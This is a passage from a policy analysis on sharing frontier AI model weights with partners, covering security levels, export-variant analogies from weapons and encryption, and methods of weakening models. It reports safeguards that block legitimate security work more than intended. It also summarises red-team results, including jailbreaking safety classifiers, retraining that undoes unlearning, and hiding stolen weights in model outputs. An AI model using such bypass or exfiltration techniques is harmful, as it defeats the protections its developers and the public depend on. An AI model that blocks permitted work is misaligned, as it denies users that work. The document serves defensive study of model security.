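A 1-megabit-per-second link could carry almost 80 times as much as SL4 permits. The SL4 cap would allow about 400 tokens of plain text per second, enough for eight simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second each. That could be enough for a small team of analysts on a classified network but is far too little for a national health service. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these caps, and some thought they would severely harm legitimate use. The caps are most practical for small, isolated sites, which also have the best reason to hold a copy of the weights.

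A cap only delays a theft, and the partner has to find the intruder before it is complete. RAND notes that most advanced state operations last for years before anyone discovers them, so a 93-day delay may achieve very little. The cap also has to be in the hardware, because an intruder who controls the server could change a software setting. It does not stop someone from walking out with a disk.

An intruder could also smuggle out the weights by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the answers for hidden data, aiming to make an undetected theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

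### If the developer's own copy is insecure

A thief needs only one copy, so a model held at two sites is no safer than the less secure site. A partner might use the same point to argue that refusing it a copy protects very little if a foreign intelligence service can already steal the weights from the developer.

A partner can argue that its copy adds little risk because the model may be stolen from the developer anyway, but this argument depends on that theft being close to certain. Suppose the chance of theft in a year is *d* at the developer's site and *p* at the partner's, and the two are independent. The chance that the model is stolen from at least one site is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*), so the partner's copy adds *p*(1 − *d*). To take invented numbers, if the risk is 20% at the partner's site and 90% at the developer's, the extra copy adds two percentage points. If the developer's risk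 is 10%, it adds 18 points.

The likelihood of theft depends on the attacker, and may range from unlikely to close to certain. A developer at SL3 can usually stop a criminal gang but probably can't stop a state's top-priority operation. If it gives a copy to a partner at SL1, the gang has a realistic chance of stealing the model. Refusing that partner a copy would therefore greatly reduce the risk of theft by the gang but have little effect on the risk of theft by the state.

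A second copy can also help a state steal the weights, because the state can choose the site where it is less likely to be noticed or already has an informant. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services conduct operations at home, so a copy abroad may face an attacker that the developer never had to consider. However, two sites that use the same software may share the same flaws, in which case the second adds less risk than the formula suggests.

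The partner's argument therefore holds only for the most capable attackers, and it is a better reason for the developer to improve its own security than to hand out copies. It also applies only to weights, since a developer with poor security can still prevent a lot of misuse by controlling who gets a login.

### Which models a partner could hold

It follows that a developer should give a partner a copy only if the partner's site meets the security level that the model's abilities call for. RAND deliberately left open which models need which level. Combining its levels with Anthropic's thresholds gives a rough answer, subject to any legal controls on exporting weights:

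| Partner's site | Most capable model it could hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One whose weights are already public | There is nothing left to protect |
| SL2 | A private model without seriously dangerous abilities | A theft would mainly cost the developer money |
| SL3 | One that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic's industry recommendation mentions only opportunistic theft, which is closer to SL2, but it protects its own such models more strongly |
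| SL4 | One that could replace rare weapons experts or automate research | Anthropic recommends roughly this level |
| SL5 | One that could automate AI research, if a state would make stealing it a top priority | Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft for this case |

A partner at SL3 that wants a model from the SL4 row can improve its site's security, use the model on the developer's servers, or accept a model with less capable weights. Fable cannot serve as that substitute for Mythos, because Fable's weights are no less capable.

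Deciding which row a partner belongs in is difficult. No certificate shows which of RAND's levels a site meets, and the developer has to judge the site by its weakest part, because good digital security doesn't make up for an unguarded door. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines AI data centres for security gaps and makes basic recommendations. Inspectors could use it as a starting point.

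RAND's security levels also fit partner-held copies badly. RAND includes sites where another organisation runs the model among the places where weights need protection, but its SL3 benchmark bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars all third parties. Taken literally, these benchmarks would prevent any partner from holding a copy above SL2. The sealed device would resolve this contradiction, because the partner would hold the device without having access to the weights inside. Until someone builds it, a developer has to decide whether a well-guarded ally counts as a third party.

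The largest omission is the hacking abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for them, and so no recommended security level. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the US government and industry run a small pilot of secure inference to find out whether advanced protections are feasible and what they cost. It also proposes that the National Security Agency offer voluntary threat detection to any site that houses frontier weights. Both would help an American host, but an allied ministry that wants Mythos on its own classified network would still have no published security level to meet.

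## What export versions of weapons show

Arms makers have long sold equipment to allies who might lose it. An enemy might capture a tank in battle, or the buyer might let a rival's engineers take it apart. Suppliers have responded by selling a weaker version, refusing the sale, or backing out when the buyer's conduct changed. Some of the results are public, so AI developers can learn from them.

### How an export variant is designed

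An American programme office starts by listing a weapon's critical technologies, whose exposure would make the weapon less effective in combat or shorten its useful life. It can leave some of them out of the foreign version or reduce their performance, which the Pentagon calls differential capability. It can also fit anti-tamper protection to the sensitive parts that remain, so that an engineer who opens the weapon learns as little as possible.

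GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) describes two anti-tamper techniques. Encryption scrambles the weapon's software, and a thin opaque coating makes a chip hard to remove or dissect without badly damaging it. Designers can use both on the same chip. The Pentagon expects these measures only to delay or discourage reverse engineering, but if the delay is long enough, the secret may have lost its value by the time someone learns it.

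Deciding what counts as critical is hard. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In another case, two military services used the same technology, but at first only one protected it, so anyone who got hold of the unprotected weapon could have learned about both. AI developers can make the same mistake with older models. When Fable's safeguards stopped Zhipu from distilling its hacking abilities, the company turned to Claude Opus 4.6.

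The Pentagon also controls when a weapon can be offered and exported. DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter in the manual of the agency that manages American arms sales, bars officials from formally offering a weapon with critical technology until a specialist office has approved the anti-tamper plan in writing. Testing must finish 60 days before export, and the weapon can't leave until the same office accepts the results.

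### Why the Pentagon plans for export early

Federal law requires the Secretary of Defense to do this work. Section 4067 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Technology protection features activities*, covers "technical modifications necessary to protect critical program information", including anti-tamper measures. The contractor must pay half the cost of making a system exportable, unless the Secretary sets a different share for good cause. For some systems, the Secretary can let the contractor treat its share as an allowable research cost, so the government may end up reimbursing part of it.

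The programme that does this, Defense Exportability Features, began as a pilot in the 2011 budget year. It pays first for feasibility studies and then for design work, according to DoD's *Defense Exportability Features*. The programme aims to show that planning for export from the start lowers costs and makes weapons available to foreign buyers sooner. It has included a glide bomb, a naval radar, a jammer and an air-launched decoy.

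Planning early for export has since become the general rule. According to a 2020 DSCA policy memo, major programmes must design for export unless they have a waiver for a US-only design. In April 2025 the White House's *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* ordered a plan to make exportability a requirement early in the acquisition process.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Defense Exportability Program* (2017), a budget document, gives the reasons. Leaving export until late raises costs, delays delivery, and makes it more likely that a hurried sale will expose sensitive technology. The document puts no figure on the extra cost. In 2004 GAO found that the Pentagon had never systematically collected the costs of anti-tamper protection, but individual programmes supplied estimates:

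| Programme | Cost of anti-tamper protection | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, a 10% rise in total unit cost | The largest buyer might have to order fewer |
| One with no money set aside | $56 million, a 10% budget increase | Work waited for separate funding |
| One that rejected some of its contractor's proposals | $12.5 million, down from $35 million | Contributed to a six-month delay |
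| One with two critical technologies | $87 million, half of it for testing | Up to five years' work, to begin only if the Pentagon approved export |

These estimates cover the whole cost of protection, so they don't show how much the programmes would have saved by starting earlier. However, several programmes with large cost increases or delays had already reached development or a later stage. Late changes also caused technical problems. One programme applied a generic protective coating that made its system malfunction, and a national laboratory's remedy then melted key components.

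The government spends little on early planning by comparison. HigherGov's *Defense Exportability Program* lists $55.3 million for 2022 but a request of only $6.8 million for 2026, less than any of the four programmes in the table expected to need. Companies may also be reluctant to design weaker versions. In CNAS's *Designing for Export* (2020), a former senior State Department official asked why firms find it easier to seek approval for high-end exports than to design lower-end systems. AI developers have an advantage because they usually already sell smaller models. Anthropic, for example, offered Opus and Sonnet to defenders who were waiting for Mythos.

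### Soviet tanks

The Soviet Union kept its best tanks for its own army and sold others abroad. The CIA's *Soviet Tank Programs* (1984), a declassified memo by several American intelligence agencies, reported that the T-64 had not gone "even to Warsaw Pact allies". The T-72 had gone to those allies and to Algeria, India, Iraq, Libya, Syria and Yugoslavia. Buyers did not always get the full Soviet version. According to the Federation of American Scientists, export T-72s lacked the liner that protected Soviet crews from radiation.

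The memo contains rare evidence that withholding worked. The basic T-72, which the Soviet Union had exported widely, was the only modern Soviet tank whose frontal armour American analysts had reliable details about. They couldn't predict with confidence how NATO's antitank weapons would perform against the others. The declassified text doesn't explain how the analysts learned about the T-72's armour, so they may have relied on a spy rather than a captured or purchased tank.

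Soviet allies had weaker armies partly as a result. East Germany had about 2,300 medium tanks, but only three battalions had T-72s and the rest had the much older T-55. These troops would have fought beside the Soviet army, so their weakness would also have hurt the Soviet Union in a war. Another reason for the weakness was that some allies, according to the memo, were unenthusiastic about Soviet pressure to modernise.

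In February 1991 American tanks destroyed large numbers of Iraqi T-72s and lost very few of their own. This is weak evidence of how much the Soviet features missing from the export tanks mattered, because the Iraqi crews were poorly trained and fought from fixed positions after weeks of air attack.

The Soviet policy didn't last. The memo predicted that Moscow would soon market a version of its newest tank, the T-80, outside the Warsaw Pact. In the 1990s Russia sold T-80s to Cyprus and gave others to South Korea to pay off a debt.

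### Abrams tanks in Iraq

The US Army's M1 Abrams tank has armour containing depleted uranium, a very dense metal. The United States left the uranium out of the 140 Abrams tanks it sold to Iraq, which began to arrive in 2010. Islamic State fighters captured some of these tanks when they overran much of northern and western Iraq in 2014. That year, an American official told The New York Times that insurgents had damaged 28 Iraqi Abrams tanks and that missiles had fully penetrated the armour of five.

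Withholding the uranium armour kept its design from Islamic State, but the group had no weapons laboratory and could not have done much with it. The greater benefit may have been keeping the design from Iran. American inspectors later reported that Iranian-backed militias in Iraq had obtained as many as nine Abrams tanks. If those militias let Iranian engineers examine one, the engineers would not have found the uranium armour. A supplier that considers only who is likely to take a weapon first may therefore underestimate the benefit of withholding its better technology.

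It is unclear how much the weaker export armour harmed Iraqi crews. The best Abrams armour is at the front, so it might not have stopped a missile that hit the side, and it would have made no difference to an abandoned tank.

### The F-22 and the F-35

In 1997 Congress banned exports of the F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its time. Japan badly wanted to buy it, but in 2007 Japanese police discovered that a sailor had taken home secret data on Aegis, an American missile defence system, which strengthened the case against a sale. An export version would also have been expensive, because nobody had planned one. In 2009 a senior US senator told Japan that each aircraft could cost $250 million or more.

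The ban meant that no ally could lose an F-22, but it also ruled out foreign orders that might have kept the factory open. The last aircraft left the production line in late 2011. Japan chose the American F-35 that December, and in 2022 it agreed to develop a new fighter with Britain and Italy. The ban could not prevent theft from the manufacturers' computers. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal military data from American contractors, and court documents in the case described stolen F-22 files.

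The United States withdrew its sale of the F-35 to Turkey after years of cooperation. Turkey had joined the F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 aircraft, and made more than 900 of the parts. It then bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that Russia would use the system's radar to learn how to detect the F-35. Turkey received the first S-400 components on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later.

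The removal protected the aircraft by stopping Turkey from operating them alongside the S-400. It worked because the aircraft already built for Turkey were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training on them. The Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million to find new suppliers for the parts. Turkey still kept the S-400 and continued developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

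### Export-grade encryption

The case most relevant to AI is encryption software. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could easily export a product only if it used short keys, commonly 40 bits long, while American customers could have 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 300 trillion trillion times as many 128-bit keys as 40-bit keys. The government wanted to keep foreign encryption weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break.

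Other people could break it too. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, cracked a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took him eight days, using spare computing time at his institute.

American websites had foreign visitors, so they needed to handle both strengths of encryption. The designers of SSL, the system that secures web connections, therefore included weak export settings alongside the strong ones. Each time a browser connected to a website, the software on both sides selected which settings to use. The United States lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000, but the export settings stayed in the software. Removing them could have cut off people with old browsers, and most website operators had probably forgotten the settings were there.

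In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK, which worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to ask for the export version.
3. The website still supports that version, so it sends a weak 512-bit public key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
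5. The attacker works out the matching private key and can then read and alter the traffic.

The last step took about seven hours on rented computers and cost about $100. Many websites used the same weak key for long periods, so attackers could often reuse the result. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates still supported export keys, including the National Security Agency's public site. Safari, Internet Explorer and Android's built-in browser all had the bug.

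Logjam, disclosed two months later, applied the same trick to a different method of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the design of the system. When a website signed its reply, the signature did not cover the strength of encryption it had chosen, so the browser couldn't tell that an attacker had changed the choice. Most of the vulnerable websites also relied on the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break each connection in roughly a minute. About 8% of the million most popular secure websites were vulnerable.

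So a measure meant to weaken foreigners' security left Americans exposed 15 years after the government had largely abandoned it. The benefits to the United States in the 1990s are secret, though the NSA presumably read some messages it otherwise could not have. Nobody has shown that criminals used FREAK or Logjam on a large scale, so the known harm is the exposure and the work of repairing so much software.

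Foreign customers had also found alternatives. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of them used strong encryption. One free program, SSLeay, came from Australian programmers who were not subject to the American rules. Its successor, OpenSSL, later secured a large share of the world's websites.

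### Armed drones from China

Buyers of armed drones also found another supplier. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement under which members usually refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For years the United States sold armed Reaper drones only to Britain. It turned down requests from Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and both bought from China, which is not a member.

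According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered 153 armed drones to 13 countries between 2014 and 2018, while the United States delivered five, all to Britain. Some of China's customers would probably have bought its drones even if American ones had been available, because China's were much cheaper.

The Chinese drones were a poorer substitute. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019. That same year, an American inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was in full working order. But the refusals did not keep armed drones out of the region. The Emirates flew Chinese drones over Libya, and American conditions on use did not apply to those drones.

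The United States lost business and influence by restricting drone exports, and then gave up much of the restriction anyway. It loosened its policy in 2018 and again in 2020, and in November 2020 it notified Congress of a plan to sell the Emirates up to 18 armed MQ-9B drones.

Japan had nowhere to buy an equivalent of the F-22, so that ban held while the aircraft was in production, but Jordan could get a usable drone elsewhere within a few years. For exceptions to NDP-1, DSCA requires officials to consider whether foreign suppliers offer comparable systems, and an AI developer should do the same before it refuses a partner. A partner may also leave without being refused anything. Abramson and Klare (2026) reported doubts in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* about whether NATO countries would keep buying American weapons under a policy that gives priority to allies who invest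 in their own defence.

### How strong the evidence is

Few cases are well documented, and they are not a fair sample. Captured tanks appear in photographs and cancelled sales make the news, but an export variant that works as intended attracts little attention. GAO notes that the anti-tamper methods on a particular weapon are usually classified, so outsiders can't check whether they delayed anyone.

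The main difficulty in judging export versions is that nobody can observe the leaks they prevent. If no enemy appears to have learned the secret of the Abrams armour, that may be because the United States withheld it, because no enemy had the skill to study it, or because an enemy learned it and kept quiet. The lost orders, new competitors and weaker allies that result from withholding are easier to see, which probably makes the policy look worse than it is.

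The CIA memo is the best evidence of a benefit because it records what the Soviet Union's main rival did not know. It took 27 years to become public, and AI developers are unlikely to see a similar document from a foreign intelligence service while it could still help them.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weapons wear out and need spare parts, so a supplier keeps some power over the buyer after delivery. Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution, and the United States cut off spare parts afterward. Iran kept some of them flying for decades by smuggling parts and stripping other aircraft, but it could never use the whole fleet as intended. Model weights need no spare parts, so a copy works as well after ten years as on the first day, although newer models will have overtaken it. A developer that provides API access instead of the weights keeps more power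 over its partner than a fighter supplier has over a buyer.

Weapons are also far harder to copy than AI models. Someone who steals a tank needs engineers, materials and a factory to make more. An export variant mainly protects the knowledge of how to build the weapon. With stolen model weights, a thief can run as many copies as their computers allow without understanding how the model works. The first theft of a model does more damage, so an AI developer has more reason than an arms maker to withhold capability before handing anything over.

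An Iraqi Abrams tank has no uranium armour for an engineer to find. But when a developer trains a model not to use a skill, the skill may still be in the weights, and further training might bring it back. A smaller model that never had the skill is a closer match to the Iraqi tank.

The parts of a tank are also easier to separate than the skills of a model. Changing the armour does not make the gun less accurate. A model uses much of the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it, so a developer that removes one ability may damage the other. A developer that wants to protect a bank from hackers could therefore give it a tool that misses some of the flaws in the bank's software.

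The comparison with export-grade encryption avoids many of these problems because the encryption was software that anyone could copy. Its weak and strong versions were also settings in the same system, much as Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. The 2015 attacks worked by switching the setting. An attacker would want to switch from Fable's strict safeguards to Mythos's relaxed ones, so Anthropic has to ensure that no user message can change which safeguards apply.

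Encryption also shows how a weaker tool can harm people who never received it. If a partner with a less capable model misses a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software stays exposed, including the developer's own customers. The export settings lasted so long partly because nobody had set a date for removing them. A developer could set an end date for each weakened model at release.

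## Making a weaker model and testing that it stays weak

Some methods of weakening a model keep a skill out of its weights, while others leave the skill there and only block its use. The difference hardly matters when a customer logs in to use the model, but someone who steals the weights might be able to remove the block and recover the skill.

| Method | How it works | Is the skill in the weights? | What a thief of the weights gets |
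|---|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller model | The partner gets a model that never had the strong model's abilities | Only at the weaker model's level | The weaker model |
| Leaving a skill out of training | The developer gives the model no practice at it | Partly, because general ability supplies some of it | A model with part of the skill |
| Filtering training data | The developer removes text on the subject before training | Mostly not | A model that the thief would have to teach |
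| Unlearning | The developer trains a finished model to do badly at the subject | Usually, in suppressed form | Most of the skill, after a little retraining |
| Removable parts | The developer confines the skill to certain weights during training, then deletes them | Mostly not | A model that the thief would have to teach |
| Safeguard classifiers | Separate models detect risky requests and block or redirect them | Yes, in full | The strong model without its safeguards |

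Anthropic used several of these methods in 2026 and published test scores for the results, so its models are the best available comparison.

### What the hacking tests measure

An attacker first finds a flaw in a program and then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner never intended. Defenders constantly need to find flaws. They need exploits less often, mainly to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic's tests measure the two skills in different proportions:

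| Test | What the model has to do | How Anthropic scores it |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a general description | Share of 1,507 flaws reproduced on the first try |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find a flaw in open-source software without hints, then exploit it | Share of about 830 targets where it at least causes a crash; number of complete exploits |
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into attacks | Average number of steps towards a full exploit, out of 16 |
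| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into a working exploit | Share of 250 attempts that succeed |
| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | Share of attempts that succeed, averaged over nine challenges |

The scores below come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026), and for Opus 5 (2026). Anthropic tested all of these models with safeguards turned off, so the scores reflect the capabilities in the weights.

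| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 73.1% | 78.8% | Not run | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | No figure | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
| Firefox 147 | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | No figure | 24.4% | 33.7% | No figure | 47.0% |

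Anthropic reran some tests, so its system cards differ slightly on a few scores. In one larger conflict, the June card reports that Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets, but the other two cards show that it failed on that share.

A weaker model can look almost as strong as the best one or far behind it, depending on the test. Opus 4.8 scores about four percentage points below Mythos Preview on CyberGym, but 62 points below it on Firefox 147. Anthropic dropped CyberGym in July 2026 because the best models were scoring too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. To check whether a model is really weaker, a developer needs tests on which the strong model scores well below the maximum.

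### Offering an older or less capable model

The simplest method is to give the partner a model that never reached the strong model's level. Its weights contain no hidden capabilities, so anyone who steals them gets only the weaker model. The drawback, which Shevlane identified in OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-2, is that the model is worse at everything.

The product table for Mythos 5.2 shows the size of that loss. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 58.7% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model released seven weeks earlier. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance work, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. A restriction aimed at hackers would therefore also deprive a partner of much of the help it wanted with chemistry or paperwork.

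A cheaper model may also not stay weaker for long. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the new model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test reported. Without safeguards, it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, against 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. So a developer should promise a partner a specific model rather than "the current Opus". Otherwise, an ordinary upgrade will give the partner the abilities the developer was withholding.

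### Leaving hacking out of training

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about a week after it restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, which means lowering them while leaving its other abilities alone. Opus 4.7 was poor at exploits but still reproduced 73.1% of the CyberGym flaws. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction could show how much this achieved.

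Anthropic chose not to train the next two Opus models on hacking tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, but both still improved at hacking. Opus 4.8 completed two full exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5 completed 99 in the same number of attempts, compared with 132 for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz it caused a crash on 79.4% of targets, almost the same share as Mythos 5, but wrote less than a third as many complete exploits. This is probably because finding a flaw mostly requires reading code closely and checking whether it works as it should, which any good programmer does. Writing an exploit for a modern browser takes specialised knowledge that ordinary programming rarely requires. If so, a developer can limit a model's skill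 at writing exploits by not teaching it some of that knowledge, but can't limit its skill at finding flaws without making it a worse programmer.

This uneven result suits many partners. A software company can use Opus 5 to find and fix flaws in its code, and a thief who copied the weights would get a model that is worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show a limit to this. The institute ran early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one attack in eight of ten attempts, compared with six for Mythos 5. On a better defended network, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. The institute judged all three models "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly secured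 networks once inside.

The two sets of results are compatible, because an intruder who finds a reused password may not need a new exploit. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 against a well-built browser, but perhaps not against a small business. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, so the results are weaker evidence about large companies with security teams.

### Filtering the training data

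A model that never practises a skill can still pick some of it up during pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous body of text. Filtering removes the text relevant to that skill before pretraining begins.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text over 10,000 training steps. The models were substantially resistant to this, and remained so more than ten times longer than models protected by earlier methods applied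 after pretraining.

That is impressive compared with the alternatives but modest given a serious thief's resources. By a standard estimate, retraining a model this small on 300 million tokens would take one high-end AI chip less than a day. Retraining a larger model would cost more, but a state that could steal frontier weights could probably afford it. The experiment did not establish the most retraining the models could withstand.

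Filtering may work better for larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model was about as poor at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing tokens also harmed other abilities less than removing documents did.

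O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. A partner with an internet connection could therefore undo part of the filtering without changing the weights.

Hacking would be harder to filter out of training data than biology, because text about virology is fairly easy to separate from other text, while text about security flaws is mixed in with text about programming. Opus 5 became good at finding flaws without being deliberately trained to, so a filter strict enough to prevent this would probably also remove much of the text that makes the model good at programming. The developer would also have to train a new model from scratch, which is an expensive way to serve one partner.

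### Unlearning and removable parts

Unlearning takes less computing than training a new model because it starts from a finished one. The developer trains that model further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject, while checking that it still does well on others. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up.

Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 or fewer steps of retraining could undo leading unlearning methods. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gave more direct evidence in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost. The models then recovered 88% of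 their original accuracy on other lost facts. Those facts were not in the retraining data and could not be guessed from it, so they must still have been in the weights.

For this reason, a developer should not treat an unlearned model as a weak one when deciding whether to hand over its weights. Unlearning is more useful as an extra obstacle when the weights stay on the developer's servers and the partner has only a login. Even then, it offers little protection if the partner can fine-tune the model.

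Distillation can make unlearning last longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues train a partly randomised copy of the model on the unlearned model's outputs. The copy picks up the unlearned model's behaviour but not all of its hidden capabilities. In their tests, this could be as durable as perfect data filtering while using 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. That is less compute than filtering takes, but much more than ordinary unlearning.

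Confining a skill to removable parts of the network requires planning before training:

1. The developer labels some of the training text as belonging to the restricted subject.
2. It sets aside a small part of the model's weights for that subject.
3. When the model trains on the labelled text, only the reserved weights change.
4. After training, the developer deletes them from the copy it gives to the partner.

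Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), removing knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as after RMU. The method also worked better than filtering when some text was mislabelled, because related knowledge tends to collect in the reserved weights even when the label is missing.

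A single training run could produce a full model for the developer and a weaker one for the partner, with the difference built into the weights. This is the closest AI equivalent of an export variant. But the test used a tiny model and a subject with much clearer boundaries than hacking.

| Method | Known resistance to retraining |
|---|---|
| Unlearning a finished model | As few as 16 steps undid leading methods |
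| Removable parts | Seven times as many steps as after RMU |
| Filtering documents | Substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |

The experiments used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery, so the order of the rows is only approximate. The experiments also concern knowledge more than skill. It is easier to test whether a model has lost facts about viruses than whether it has lost the ability to plan an attack.

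### Placing safeguards in front of a strong model

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so its hacking ability is blocked and not absent. When a request arrives, the system works like this:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic.
2. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the exchange to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests.
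3. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the exchange.
4. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to a recent Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. At launch this was Opus 4.8. Customers using the API get an error message unless they have chosen to allow the switch.

The safeguards cover hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building frontier AI models. Claude Security avoids some of the problem by returning only findings, but Fable has to screen whatever its users type.

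Blocking can sharply reduce a skill. Their default safeguards cut Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym from 78.8% to 1.0% and Opus 4.7's from 73.1% to 7.1%. With these on, neither model scored any points on Firefox 147. On ExploitBench, Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some work before being flagged.

Fable 5's blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. The help users can get therefore depends partly on the second model. In July, Anthropic began sending Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a stronger model, so Fable's users could get more help with biology without any change to Fable.

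Safeguards also have to withstand people who try to get around them. In one test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 attempts and backtrack whenever it was blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that older models could usually do, so a failure suggested that the safeguards had worked rather than that the task was too hard.

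Human testers made more progress:

- The UK's AI Security Institute needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days it could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but not a reliable, complete attack. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.
- In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Two succeeded, each on a single task. The participants had no API access and couldn't go back after a block, which made the contest easier to defend than real use would be.
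- Trajectory Labs, a security testing company, got Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It took five days to adapt an existing method to the launch version.

Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would respond quickly to any general bypass. That is a reasonable standard for a service it can update overnight. Still, a reported bypass came before the US government's export order later in June.

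None of this helps if the weights are stolen. Anthropic acknowledged in the same system card that a sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology skills without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

### What blocking costs honest users

Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the safeguards at launch, but the rate varies widely between users, from novelists who may never trigger them to security analysts who may trigger them all day.

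Opus 4.8 with safeguards could reproduce only 1% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test. This is a loss for the analyst, because reproducing a flaw is a routine way to check whether a patch works. The safeguards blocked more than Anthropic's stated policy called for, which was to leave vulnerability detection unblocked because most people who do it have good reasons. The safeguards may have treated code that triggers a flaw as an exploit.

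Users complained that Fable's safeguards hindered coding, security, some biological research and the development of AI models, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. It then relaxed the safeguards in stages. Opus 5 could look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Anthropic expected the safeguards on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

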